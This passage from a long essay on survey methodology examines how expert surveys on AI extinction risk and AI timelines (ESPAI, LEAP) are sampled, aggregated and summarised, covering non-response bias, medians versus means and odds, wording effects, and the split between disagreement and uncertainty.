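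Some sceptics may be missing from the survey because they have considered the extinction argument at length, find it foolish and delete any email that seems connected with it. The median among respondents who had hardly thought about the argument doesn't measure these sceptics' views. Also, people with no real opinion may write 5% because it looks like a suitably small number.

Equal medians are also weaker evidence than they seem that two groups have similar views. Answers cluster on round numbers, so one group can be noticeably more worried than another and still have the same median. For example, on the question about long-run impacts, about a fifth of respondents gave the worst outcome a chance of at least 5% but less than 10%.

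Two tables in the same appendix seem to conflict. In one, 34% of those who had thought little about the subject gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 71% of those who had thought a lot. In the other, the median for the same outcome is 5% among those who had "thought more". If 71% of a group answer above 10%, its median must also be above 10%, so either one table is wrong or the two group people differently. Outsiders may be able to find out which from ESPAI's anonymised responses.

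### Familiarity and concern

A smaller survey also shows why it matters who finds the subject interesting. Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and got 111 answers, a response rate of 10%. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, one of ESPAI's six venues. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that fellowship.

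Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about risk. Those least concerned about risk tended to know the safety concepts least well. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57.

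Field infers that the gap in knowledge affects how people judge the risk, and that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. But worry could equally affect knowledge, since worried people have a reason to read about safety. Part of the pattern may also come from how the sample was put together, because safety researchers know the terms from their job and many presumably took it because they were worried. But the sample included at most about ten of them, so they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

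If people who are more familiar with AI are both more concerned about it and more willing to answer, the published figure will be too high, whether familiarity leads to concern or concern leads to familiarity. ESPAI's respondents show the link between familiarity and concern, with a median probability for extinction or similar of 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal. Nobody has measured whether familiarity makes people more willing to answer, because non-respondents don't report how familiar they are with the topic.

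AI Impacts acknowledges non-response bias as a limitation and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the results change. Higher payments may not raise the response rate, since one of the organisers said in an online discussion that an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered it. The bound shows why a small follow-up with a high response rate would be worthwhile. If the organisers drew 200 names at random from their list and persuaded 160 of them to answer, by telephone if necessary, the median of everyone on the list would have to lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of those answers, give or take about eight points for sampling error. The 2,778 ordinary responses can't provide a comparable guarantee.

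### Fifty-nine people who agreed to share

The Summit's organisers acknowledge that reporting answers only from people who agreed to share them adds sampling bias, on top of the bias in who attended. People whose answers would surprise their employer or friends have the most reason to withhold consent, and a private survey is meant to collect those answers.

The write-up doesn't give the number who refused, but the bound limits how much their answers could have changed the median. If at least two thirds of those who answered also consented, the median of all the answers must lie within the published interquartile range of 14% to 50%. That range is wide, but even its lower end is above ESPAI's median. If the organisers had given the total number of completed forms, readers could have worked out the exact limits without compromising anyone's privacy.

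Critics were more bothered by who was invited. One commenter on the write-up described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, ask them to read memos by the most prominent holders of those ideas, poll them, and then announce that the leaders of the field agree. The commenter guessed that the people invited represent perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

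An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain views, but thought the memos had less influence on the answers. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos the platform showed first, many attendees would have formed opinions on these questions long before, and many had probably completed the survey before reading any memos, though the organiser did not have full data on this. The dates on the forms might show whether the memos mattered. If people who answered late, when they had access to the memos, gave the same answers as those who answered early, the memos had little influence. The dates would not show whether attendees were invited because they already shared the same opinions.

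Another critic named several groups, such as academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development, who also claim to care about existential risk but belong to a different intellectual camp. An attendee replied that about half of these groups had decent representation. The critic was more worried that a gathering of this size averages the views of a few real leaders with those of many other people. A median can't show whether that happened, because it gives every respondent equal weight.

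### Why readers cannot correct a median

Pollsters adjust for lopsided samples by reweighting the answers. If a sample contains half as many women as it should, each woman's answer counts double. Reweighting requires knowing which answers came from women, and a published median doesn't include that information.

The five experts in the earlier panel answered 1%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 50%. If one of them works for an AI company, and company staff make up two fifths of the profession, her answer should have a weight of 40% and the other four should have 15% each. The published median is 5% whichever answer is hers, but the corrected median is 3% if she said 1% or 3%, and 20% if she said 20% or 50%.

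Separate medians for each group would help a little. The median of a mixed group always lies between the groups' medians, though it isn't necessarily their average. ESPAI's academics and industry researchers had the same median, 5%, so reweighting the two groups could not move the combined median away from 5%. When the groups' medians differ, readers need each group's full distribution, or the individual responses, to work out the effect of reweighting.

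Even with each respondent's answers, readers can only reweight by traits that the organiser recorded. They can't give more weight to sceptics who refuse surveys if none are in the data. Similarly, they can't correct for the people missing from the Summit results unless the organisers publish something about who those people were.

A single percentage is no easier to correct for who answered. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In ESPAI's 2024 round, according to Portfolio, only 34% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Researchers may have changed their minds since, the questions differ, and a different kind of researcher may have answered. Nobody can separate these explanations using only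 the two percentages.

### The missing laboratories

ESPAI's most awkward gap is among the people who build the most capable systems. Portfolio reports the organisers' view that the 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Many of their staff never get an invitation, and those who do may also be less inclined to reply, if they resemble the industry researchers in the 2023 comparison.

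Their absence could well affect the forecasts, since Field and colleagues found that company researchers and academics differed on explosive growth. The equal medians for academia and industry in ESPAI don't settle this, because they concern catastrophe rather than speed, and because "industry" includes every company that employs a published AI researcher.

Stronger privacy promises can't bring in people who aren't invited. To invite them, the organisers would need another list, such as the names on the companies' own technical reports. The companies that publish least would still be hard to reach, but outsiders could check the rule for choosing whom to invite, which is the main advantage of ESPAI's list. Field and colleagues relied partly on personal contacts, which work for 25 interviews but would lose that advantage.

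A stronger privacy promise might encourage employees on the list to respond. ESPAI promises to anonymise its results, but an employee may still worry that her employer could recognise her row in the public file or find out that she took part. A promise to publish only summary figures would address the first worry but not the second. No promise from the organiser would help if her company forbids staff to answer outside surveys.

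Strict anonymity would also prevent organisers from comparing respondents with non-respondents, which Grace and colleagues could do only because they knew who had responded. To keep that comparison without knowing what each person wrote, the organisers would have to store the list of participants separately from the answers, with no code to connect them.

In 2023 the organisers drew two random pilot groups, each with 5% of the addresses, and offered the $50 to only one of them. That group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. They could test two privacy promises the same way and compare the response rates among people at AI companies. They would probably need larger groups, since so few frontier researchers are on the list. If the stronger promise brought in more of them, the organisers could check whether the additional respondents' answers differed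 from those of colleagues who had been willing to respond without it.

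## How the answers are combined, and what a median leaves out

A survey's organiser can defend several ways of combining the answers into one figure. Suppose nine experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 90%. A journalist could correctly quote the median of 5%, the mean of 18.2%, or the geometric mean of odds, which gives about 5.8%.

### Three averages of nine answers

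The median is the fifth of the nine answers. The mean of n answers is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

For the geometric mean of odds, the organiser first converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), so that 10% becomes 1 to 9 and 90% becomes 9 to 1. She multiplies all the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

O = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n), then p = O / (1 + O)

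This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. For the nine experts, O is 0.0617, or about 1 to 16, which is a probability of 5.8%.

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds gives inconsistent results. The geometric mean of the nine probabilities of catastrophe is 4.3%, and that of the nine probabilities of escaping it is 70.3%, so the two add up to about 75% instead of 100%. With odds, it makes no difference whether the organiser asks about the catastrophe or its absence.

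The three methods react very differently when a single answer changes.

| Change to the nine answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 18.2% | 5.8% |
| The 90% becomes 99.9% | 5% | 19.3% | 9.4% |
| The 0.1% becomes 0.001% | 5% | 18.2% | 3.6% |
| The 0.1% becomes 0% | 5% | 18.2% | 0% |
| The two most worried experts drop out | 2% | 4.9% | 2.1% |

A second panel's nine members answer 1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 15%, 15% and 15%. Its median is also 5%, and its middle half also runs from 1% to 15% if the quartiles are the third and seventh answers. But its mean is only 7%. If a precaution is worth taking only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%, a policymaker who goes by the mean would take it on the first panel's answers but not on the second's. She couldn't make that choice from the median and quartiles alone, because nine answers with that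 median and those quartiles can have any mean from 6.3% to 27%.

### When an extreme answer deserves its weight

The mean suits a reader who thinks that one of the nine experts has the right picture of the world but has no idea which one. She gives each expert an equal chance of being right, so her own probability of catastrophe is the mean of their answers. The two highest answers, 40% and 90%, dominate that mean because they account for 130 of the 164.1 percentage points in the total.

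When probabilities are small, the mean barely reflects even large relative differences between them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of ESPAI's 2023 data, compares a pair of experts who say 1% and 10% with a pair who say 0.1% and 10%. The lower estimate is ten times smaller in the second pair, but the mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%.

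There is also a principled argument for using odds, because new evidence multiplies them. Suppose the nine experts learn something that doubles the odds each of them gives to catastrophe. The geometric mean of odds is then 11.0% whether the experts revise their answers before the organiser combines them or she doubles the odds of the figure she had already published. The mean is inconsistent, giving 23.8% if the experts revise first and 30.8% if the organiser revises the published mean. The median is also consistent, at 9.5% both ways.

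The weakness of the geometric mean of odds is that it treats an answer of 0.1% as a considered judgement. Adamczewski recommends it only if extreme answers can be taken at face value, and worries that many of them are overconfident. An engineer who has watched 10,000 components and seen ten fail can justify an answer of 0.1%, but a survey respondent who gives that figure for human extinction may only mean that they don't expect it to happen.

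Zeros make this much worse. A single answer of 0% makes the combined answer 0%, or leaves it undefined if someone else answered 100%. The organiser could replace each 0% with a small number, but the result then depends on which number she picks. If the least worried of the nine had answered 0%, recording it as 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.0001% would make the combined answer 5.8%, 4.6% or 2.8%.

Adamczewski found that he couldn't use the geometric mean of odds on ESPAI's forecasts of dates, because many respondents give probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. He experimented with a cap, which replaces every probability beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. With limits of 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds on ESPAI's data was roughly equal to the ordinary mean. With the same limits, the nine experts' geometric mean of odds is 18.9%, close to their mean of 18.2%. Adamczewski considers such a cap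 extreme, partly because half of ESPAI's respondents are asked when the chance of an event will reach 10% and 90%. It would be odd to ask people about those probabilities and then treat anything beyond them as noise.

The median suits a reader who trusts the order of the experts' answers but not the exact numbers. Jokes, typing errors and deliberate exaggeration can hardly move it. If the four most worried experts all wrote 99%, the median would still be 5%, whether they were exaggerating or had excellent reasons.

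None of these averages adds up evidence. Suppose two experts both start from a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each then makes a separate discovery that raises her estimate to 10%. Each discovery has multiplied the odds by 11. Someone who knew both would multiply by 121 and arrive at 55%, but the median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds of 10% and 10% are all 10%. If the two experts had read the same article, 10% would be right. The organiser can't tell which it is from the numbers alone, which is one reason to ask for people's reasoning as well. (She could also give more weight to experts with good track records, if they had any on questions like this.)

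### Medians do not multiply

Forecasters often split a question into steps, such as whether a certain kind of AI gets built and, if so, whether it causes a disaster. Each expert can multiply her own two answers to get her probability that both happen. Multiplying the published medians instead can give a number far from the median of the experts' own products.

| | First step | Second step, given the first | Both |
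| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Expert C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Multiplying the two medians gives 0.25, nearly three times the median expert's real answer. Only expert C thinks the chance is that high.

The error can also go the other way. If the three experts give the two steps probabilities of (1, 0.2), (0.2, 1) and (0.2, 0.2), the medians multiply to 0.04, but two of the three experts' own answers multiply to 0.2. Using means doesn't avoid the problem. In the table, the product of the means is 0.25, while the mean of the products is 0.14. The two are equal only if the experts' answers for the first step are uncorrelated with their answers for the second.

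The product of ESPAI's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a median chance of disaster given HLMI can't be taken as the experts' view. People who expect HLMI early may also be the ones who expect it to go badly, or the ones who look forward to it, and the two medians are compatible with either. To tell which, an outsider would need to see both answers from the same people, and only some ESPAI respondents give both.

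The median probabilities for a set of outcomes may not add up to 100%, even when each expert's answers do. If three experts divide 100% among a good, a neutral and a bad future, and each puts 80% on a different one and 10% on each of the other two, the median for each future is 10%, for a total of 30%. Means always add up to 100%, so they are the safer choice for questions like ESPAI's on long-run impacts.

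Grace and colleagues report some results for 2023 that combine each person's answers and so cannot be worked out from medians alone. Of all respondents, 68.3% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Among people who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

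### From 5% to 10% in a year

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 1,321 answers to ESPAI's 2023 question about the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the results more than 18 months later, in 2026. According to Portfolio, the new median was 10% and the new mean was 18.3%.

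The median therefore doubled while the mean rose by about an eighth. Someone who saw only the medians would infer a much larger increase in worry than someone who saw only the means.

Answers cluster on round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% while opinion shifts and then jump to 10%, which exaggerates the change. Portfolio also gives pooled figures for three versions of the question. Of the 1,489 pooled answers, 51% were 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had written 5% instead of 10%, the pooled median would have been below 10%.

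The wording of the question can also move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts notes that one of its four questions about such outcomes that year had a median of 10%, while the general result was 5%. A change of wording within one survey therefore moved the median as far as it moved the following year. AI Impacts sensibly summarises the 2023 results as a median of at least 5%.

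The mean also helps show how high the most worried respondents' answers were, which the median alone cannot. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. These quartiles are consistent with any mean from 9% to 34%. Since the mean was about 18.3%, the most worried quarter of the researchers must have given answers averaging roughly between 37% and 62%.

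### From three points to a year

AI Impacts does more processing to get ESPAI's dates. It fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three points and then averages the curves. Adamczewski examined both steps.

A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability. This method penalizes a miss of five percentage points equally at 50% and at 99%, although the miss at 99% changes the odds far more. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave about 99.98%, which multiplied the odds by 777. Adamczewski judges that over 15% of the curves fit extremely poorly.

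Yet when he used curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed. He says he doesn't fully understand why, but suggests that most of the original fits were good enough. The curves are his own and the method behind them is proprietary, but he published every fitted curve and his code, so others can at least check how he used them. His code also replaced notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Such details can affect published dates. Grace and colleagues mention that small changes to the code and data cleaning moved the 2022 forecast for HLMI from 2059 to 2060, though the answers stayed the same.

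The averaging step matters more. For each year, AI Impacts takes the mean of all the respondents' probabilities. It could instead average the years in which respondents' curves reach a given probability, such as 50%, but this doesn't work with a mean. Among respondents asked how many years it would take for the chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) to reach 50%, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years, because a few people entered extremely large numbers.

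Taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had not found a proof. The proof is short for an odd number of steadily rising curves. For example, the median probability for 2050 is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the respondents give at least 50% for that year. Those respondents' curves reach 50% by 2050, so in that case the median year for 50% is 2050 or earlier.

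He then replaced the mean of the curves with the median. For every milestone he plotted, the median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it. For example, if the nine experts' answers were chances that HLMI will exist by some early year, the median would be 5% and the mean 18.2%, because a few people expect it soon. For a distant year, the answers might be the mirror image, from 99.9% down to 10%. The median would be 95% and the mean 81.8%, because a few people still doubt it. The median curve therefore climbs more steeply and makes the panel look more certain of the date.

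The median has a further problem for FAOL. Most respondents give FAOL a very low probability for 2040 and 2060, but for 2080 and 2100 they split into two groups, one near 0% and the other near 100%, with hardly anyone in between. The median therefore depends on which group is slightly larger, and a small change in who responds could shift it a long way. The mean would fall between the groups, where almost nobody's answer lies, but it would shift much less.

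### A combined date for two questions

Adamczewski also pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL, giving them equal weight. This change affects the 50% year far more than the other two.

| Answers used | Curves and averaging | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI only | Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only | Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
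| HLMI and FAOL | Curves through all three points, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(For FAOL, Grace and colleagues published 2116, so his version of their method comes out six years earlier.)

The 2073 date blends the answers to two questions, while 2047 comes from only one of them, so it would be a mistake to quote 2073 as a corrected version of 2047. Adamczewski also ran his preferred method on HLMI and FAOL separately and got 50% years very similar to the published ones, so the 26-year difference must come mostly from including the FAOL answers. The effect of the median appears in the last column, where the combined forecast reaches 80% by 2103, earlier than either of the other two, even though half of its weight comes from answers about FAOL.

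His reason for pooling is that people quote the earlier date and forget the later one. Of the 20 articles he looked at that cite the 2023 results, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and the other 13 gave neither. The organisers had also seen the problem. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* says that its headline forecast for HLMI was biased because it left out the answers about FAOL.

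Pooling stops readers from picking the date they prefer, but the result depends on weighting the two questions equally, and there's no particular reason to do that. If respondents understood them as different questions, 2073 doesn't answer either of them. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable when wording matters this much. His best reply is that AI Impacts already pools two other versions of the question to get 2047, so anyone who rejects pooling on principle must reject that date too.

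He suggests saying that full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103, which gives readers a much better idea of the forecast than a single year does. In a longer version he refers to "the median expert", but acknowledges that no expert was directly asked about 2048 or 2103. The median expert may not be one person either, since the middle curves in 2048 and 2103 may belong to different respondents.

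### Wording effects inside the pool

AI Impacts asks each question about dates in two ways and pools the answers. Some respondents are given probabilities and supply the years, while others are given years and supply the probabilities. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. The published forecast of 2047 was 24 years away, which matched neither group. The survey assigned respondents to the two versions at random, so differences between the people in each group can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

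Curve-fitting doesn't explain the gap either, because the gap is just as large in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates. When the question fixed the probability, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years, but when it fixed the year, the median chance didn't reach 50% until 40 years. The gap also appears for more ordinary milestones. Half of the respondents asked about 2043 gave at most a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by then, but when asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% named 2043 or later.

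One possible reason is that people who expect a milestone never to arrive can answer one version more easily than the other. Someone given fixed years can write 0% three times, and at least 15% of those asked about FAOL gave it no chance even within 50 years. People given the other version are asked when the chance will reach 90%, which assumes that it eventually will. A sceptic has to leave the question blank, enter a huge number or name a date they don't believe. That would make the fixed-years version fairer to sceptics, but Grace and colleagues say they don't know which version is more accurate.

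The choice between tasks and occupations has an even larger effect.

| ESPAI round | 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) | 50% chance of FAOL (all occupations) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see which occupation would be left to them. HLMI should therefore arrive at about the same time as FAOL or later, but respondents put HLMI decades earlier. Sarma and colleagues cite the 2023 gap as evidence of how much framing affects these surveys.

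Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they list several possible reasons for it. Respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the HLMI question. They answer the FAOL question after considering truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may estimate when companies will actually replace people, although they are told to consider only what is feasible.

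If people forgot about physical work when they answered the HLMI question, 2042 is too early as a forecast of HLMI as defined, and if they were thinking about adoption when they answered the FAOL question, 2098 is too late. The organisers could test both explanations by adding a sentence about physical work to one version and a stronger reminder about feasibility to the other. Until they do, the gap between the two dates is a better guide than either date to how firmly researchers hold their views on timing.

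### Percentages that are not probabilities, and probabilities that are not percentages

Sometimes the published figure measures something different from what readers assume. One LEAP question describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asks what percentage of the panel will then choose each as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The Institute changed its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

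The same post also describes a 2023 survey by the Institute that asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The post calls these people only "respondents", so the result shouldn't be quoted as a finding about AI experts, who may be more used to small probabilities.

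A LEAP report author replied that this is a problem of measuring very low probabilities and differs from the usual effects of phrasing. That seems fair, and the examples may have mattered as much as the format, since people who have just read about lightning have a reason to think of odds of one in millions. But the reply gives little reason to trust the 5%. No method of combining the answers would solve the problem either, since the mean of the two medians is 2.5% and their geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 17,000.

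We don't know whether ESPAI's 5% has the same weakness. AI Impacts calls its finding robust because four differently worded questions gave similar answers, but all four asked for percentages, so their agreement can't rule out an effect of the format. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may well write 1 in a percentage box without considering whether she means one in a hundred or one in a million. To test this, the organisers could give a few hundred randomly chosen researchers the "1 in X" version, half of them without the examples. If the median in that group were 1 in 1,000, the percentage format would explain much of the 5%.

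## What the published spread measures

A range printed beside a median can describe how far the experts disagree, how unsure each of them is, or how much the median might have differed with another random sample of experts. Any one of these three ranges can be wide while the other two are narrow.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) gives several ranges for the same forecast. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. The middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, which measures their disagreement. Each expert also gave a low and a high figure, with a 25% chance that the truth would fall below the low one and a 25% chance that it would exceed the high one. The medians of those answers were 9% and 28%, which indicates how unsure a typical expert was. The two ranges are close here, but they don't have to be. LEAP's organisers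 also combined all the experts' beliefs into one probability distribution, whose middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

### Two panels, one curve

Like ESPAI's combined curve, this pooled curve is an average of the experts' individual curves. Drawing an outcome from it is the same as picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome from her curve. Its variance, the average squared distance from its mean, splits exactly into two parts:

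total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

In symbols, Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | I)] + Var(E[Y | I]), where Y is the outcome and I is a randomly chosen expert. The first term is the experts' own uncertainty and the second is their disagreement.

Suppose every expert on panel A gives the same forecast for the arrival of AGI, centered on 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years. Each expert on panel B has a standard deviation of only 3 years, but the experts' central dates vary around 2050 with a standard deviation of 14.7 years. The total variance (the standard deviation squared) is 15² for panel A and 3² + 14.7² for panel B, which are almost equal. If all these distributions are normal and panel B is large, the two pooled curves look the same.

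| | Panel A | Panel B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle half of the pooled curve | 2040 to 2060 | 2040 to 2060 |
| Middle half of the experts' central dates | 2050 to 2050 | 2040 to 2060 |
| A typical expert's own middle half | 2040 to 2060 | 2048 to 2052 |
| Share of the variance due to disagreement | 0% | 96% |

A policymaker should treat these panels differently. Panel A's experts agree that nobody knows the date, so consulting more people like them is pointless. Most of panel B's experts must be badly overconfident, because each was about 95% sure of being within six years of the date, yet about two thirds or more of them will miss by more than that, whatever the date turns out to be. It would be worth finding out why panel B's experts disagree.

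For yes-or-no questions, an expert's percentage already expresses her uncertainty. The pooled probability is 50% whether ten experts all say 50% or five say 0% and five say 100%, but the variance is all uncertainty in the first case and all disagreement in the second. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%, a range that measures only disagreement. The same is true of any interquartile range for the probability of extinction.

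### How LEAP separates the two

If the experts in panel A choose their single dates differently, an organiser who collects one date per person can't tell panel A from panel B. LEAP's organisers instead ask for three points, usually the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each expert's own distribution. They fit a smooth curve to these points: a beta distribution for quantities with a limit at both ends, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with a limit at one end. Across all questions of this type in the first three waves, 49% of the total variance came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them.

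This asks more of respondents than a single guess does. LEAP's experts receive $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, each with five or six questions, and they write out their reasons. In the first three waves the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The organisers also offer prizes for accuracy, scored so that honest percentiles do best. For the 25th percentile, each unit by which an answer is too high costs three times as much as each unit by which it is too low. If p is the chance that the truth lies below her answer, nudging the answer upwards costs the expert 3p on average and saves her 1 − p. The two balance when p is 25%, which is what the organisers asked for. (A large prize for only the top few could still reward boldness, as the LEAP paper acknowledges.)

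The even split is less precise than it looks, because variance depends heavily on extreme outcomes and the experts describe only the middle half of their distributions. The rest comes from the fitted curve. For example, replacing a normal curve with a double-exponential curve that has the same quartiles but fatter tails multiplies the variance by 1.9. If every expert's true variance were larger than the fitted variance by that factor, the share due to their own uncertainty would be about 65% instead of 49%.

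The split also varies between questions. For work hours, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 53% for 2030. Over the same five years, the pooled standard deviation grew from 5.7 to 22 percentage points. Experts were therefore much less sure about 2030 than about 2025, but their disagreement grew even faster. For the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, the proportion of the variance due to disagreement instead fell, from 59% for 2027 to 52% for 2040.

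Profession explains little of the disagreement. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, and the differences between these groups were small and rarely statistically significant. The organisers also checked whether the respondents were representative of the people invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited, while staff of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Reweighting the answers to match the invitation list hardly changed the results.

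### Can disagreement stand in for uncertainty?

Economists have long wanted to use disagreement among forecasters as a measure of uncertainty, because most of their surveys collect only one number from each forecaster. The Survey of Professional Forecasters lets them test this measure, since its participants also assign probabilities to different ranges of growth and inflation. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) found that the spread of the single forecasts tended to understate the forecasters' own uncertainty, although the two showed some tendency to rise and fall together.

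In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) found that most single forecasts were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution, and that the rest tended to be more optimistic about the economy than that distribution implied. They also warned that the spread of single forecasts mixes differences in belief with differences in how people pick a number. Two forecasters with the same lopsided distribution will seem to disagree if one reports its peak and the other its mean.

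A similar gap appears in LEAP's forecasts of US economic growth from February 2026. For 2030, the middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 2.2% to 3.1%, a width of 0.9 points. But the median expert gave growth a 10% chance of falling below 0.6% and a 10% chance of exceeding 5.1%. If that uncertainty follows a normal curve, its middle half is about 2.4 points wide. A reader who treated the disagreement between experts as their uncertainty would have thought growth more than twice as predictable as the experts did.

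In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists and AI experts about the economy, both in general and under particular scenarios for AI progress. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would progress. The two kinds of disagreement together made up only about 16% of the total variance for growth in 2030, but about 52% for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050. The balance between disagreement and the experts' own uncertainty can therefore vary by question within the same panel, so LEAP's half-and-half figure can't be assumed to hold for a survey that didn't measure the split.

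### LEAP's latest waves

The ranges published with LEAP's headline results from April to July 2026 mostly describe the experts' own uncertainty. In the table, the AGI forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's account of wave 8, the next three rows from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), on wave 9, and the last row from its account of wave 10.

| What the experts forecast | Median | The median expert's own range |
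| --- | --- | --- |
| Year when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, if they do before 2100 | 2050 | 25% chance by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Year of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, if one happens by 2050 | 2035 | 25% chance by 2031 |
| Year when the US, UK or EU restricts the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds | 2030 | 25% chance by 2028, 75% by 2034 |
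| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031, if AI progress is rapid | $70 billion | 25% chance of $93 billion or more |
| Annual growth of advanced economies in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 5% | 10% chance of 10% or more |

The range "2039 to 2065" runs from the median of the experts' 25th percentiles to the median of their 75th percentiles, so a panel in complete agreement could have produced it. These are not the dates given by the middle half of the experts.

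The AGI dates also leave out the possibility that AGI doesn't happen this century. AGI here means a system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system exists. An expert who held all of these median views would therefore give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065. Her 50% date would be in the late 2050s, and her 75% date well after 2065.

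Differences between scenarios can also be mistaken for a spread. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period before 2100. If progress is slow, the figure is 2%. The same expert can give both estimates, so "2% to 10%" doesn't measure how much experts disagree or how unsure they are.

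### What chance does to a median

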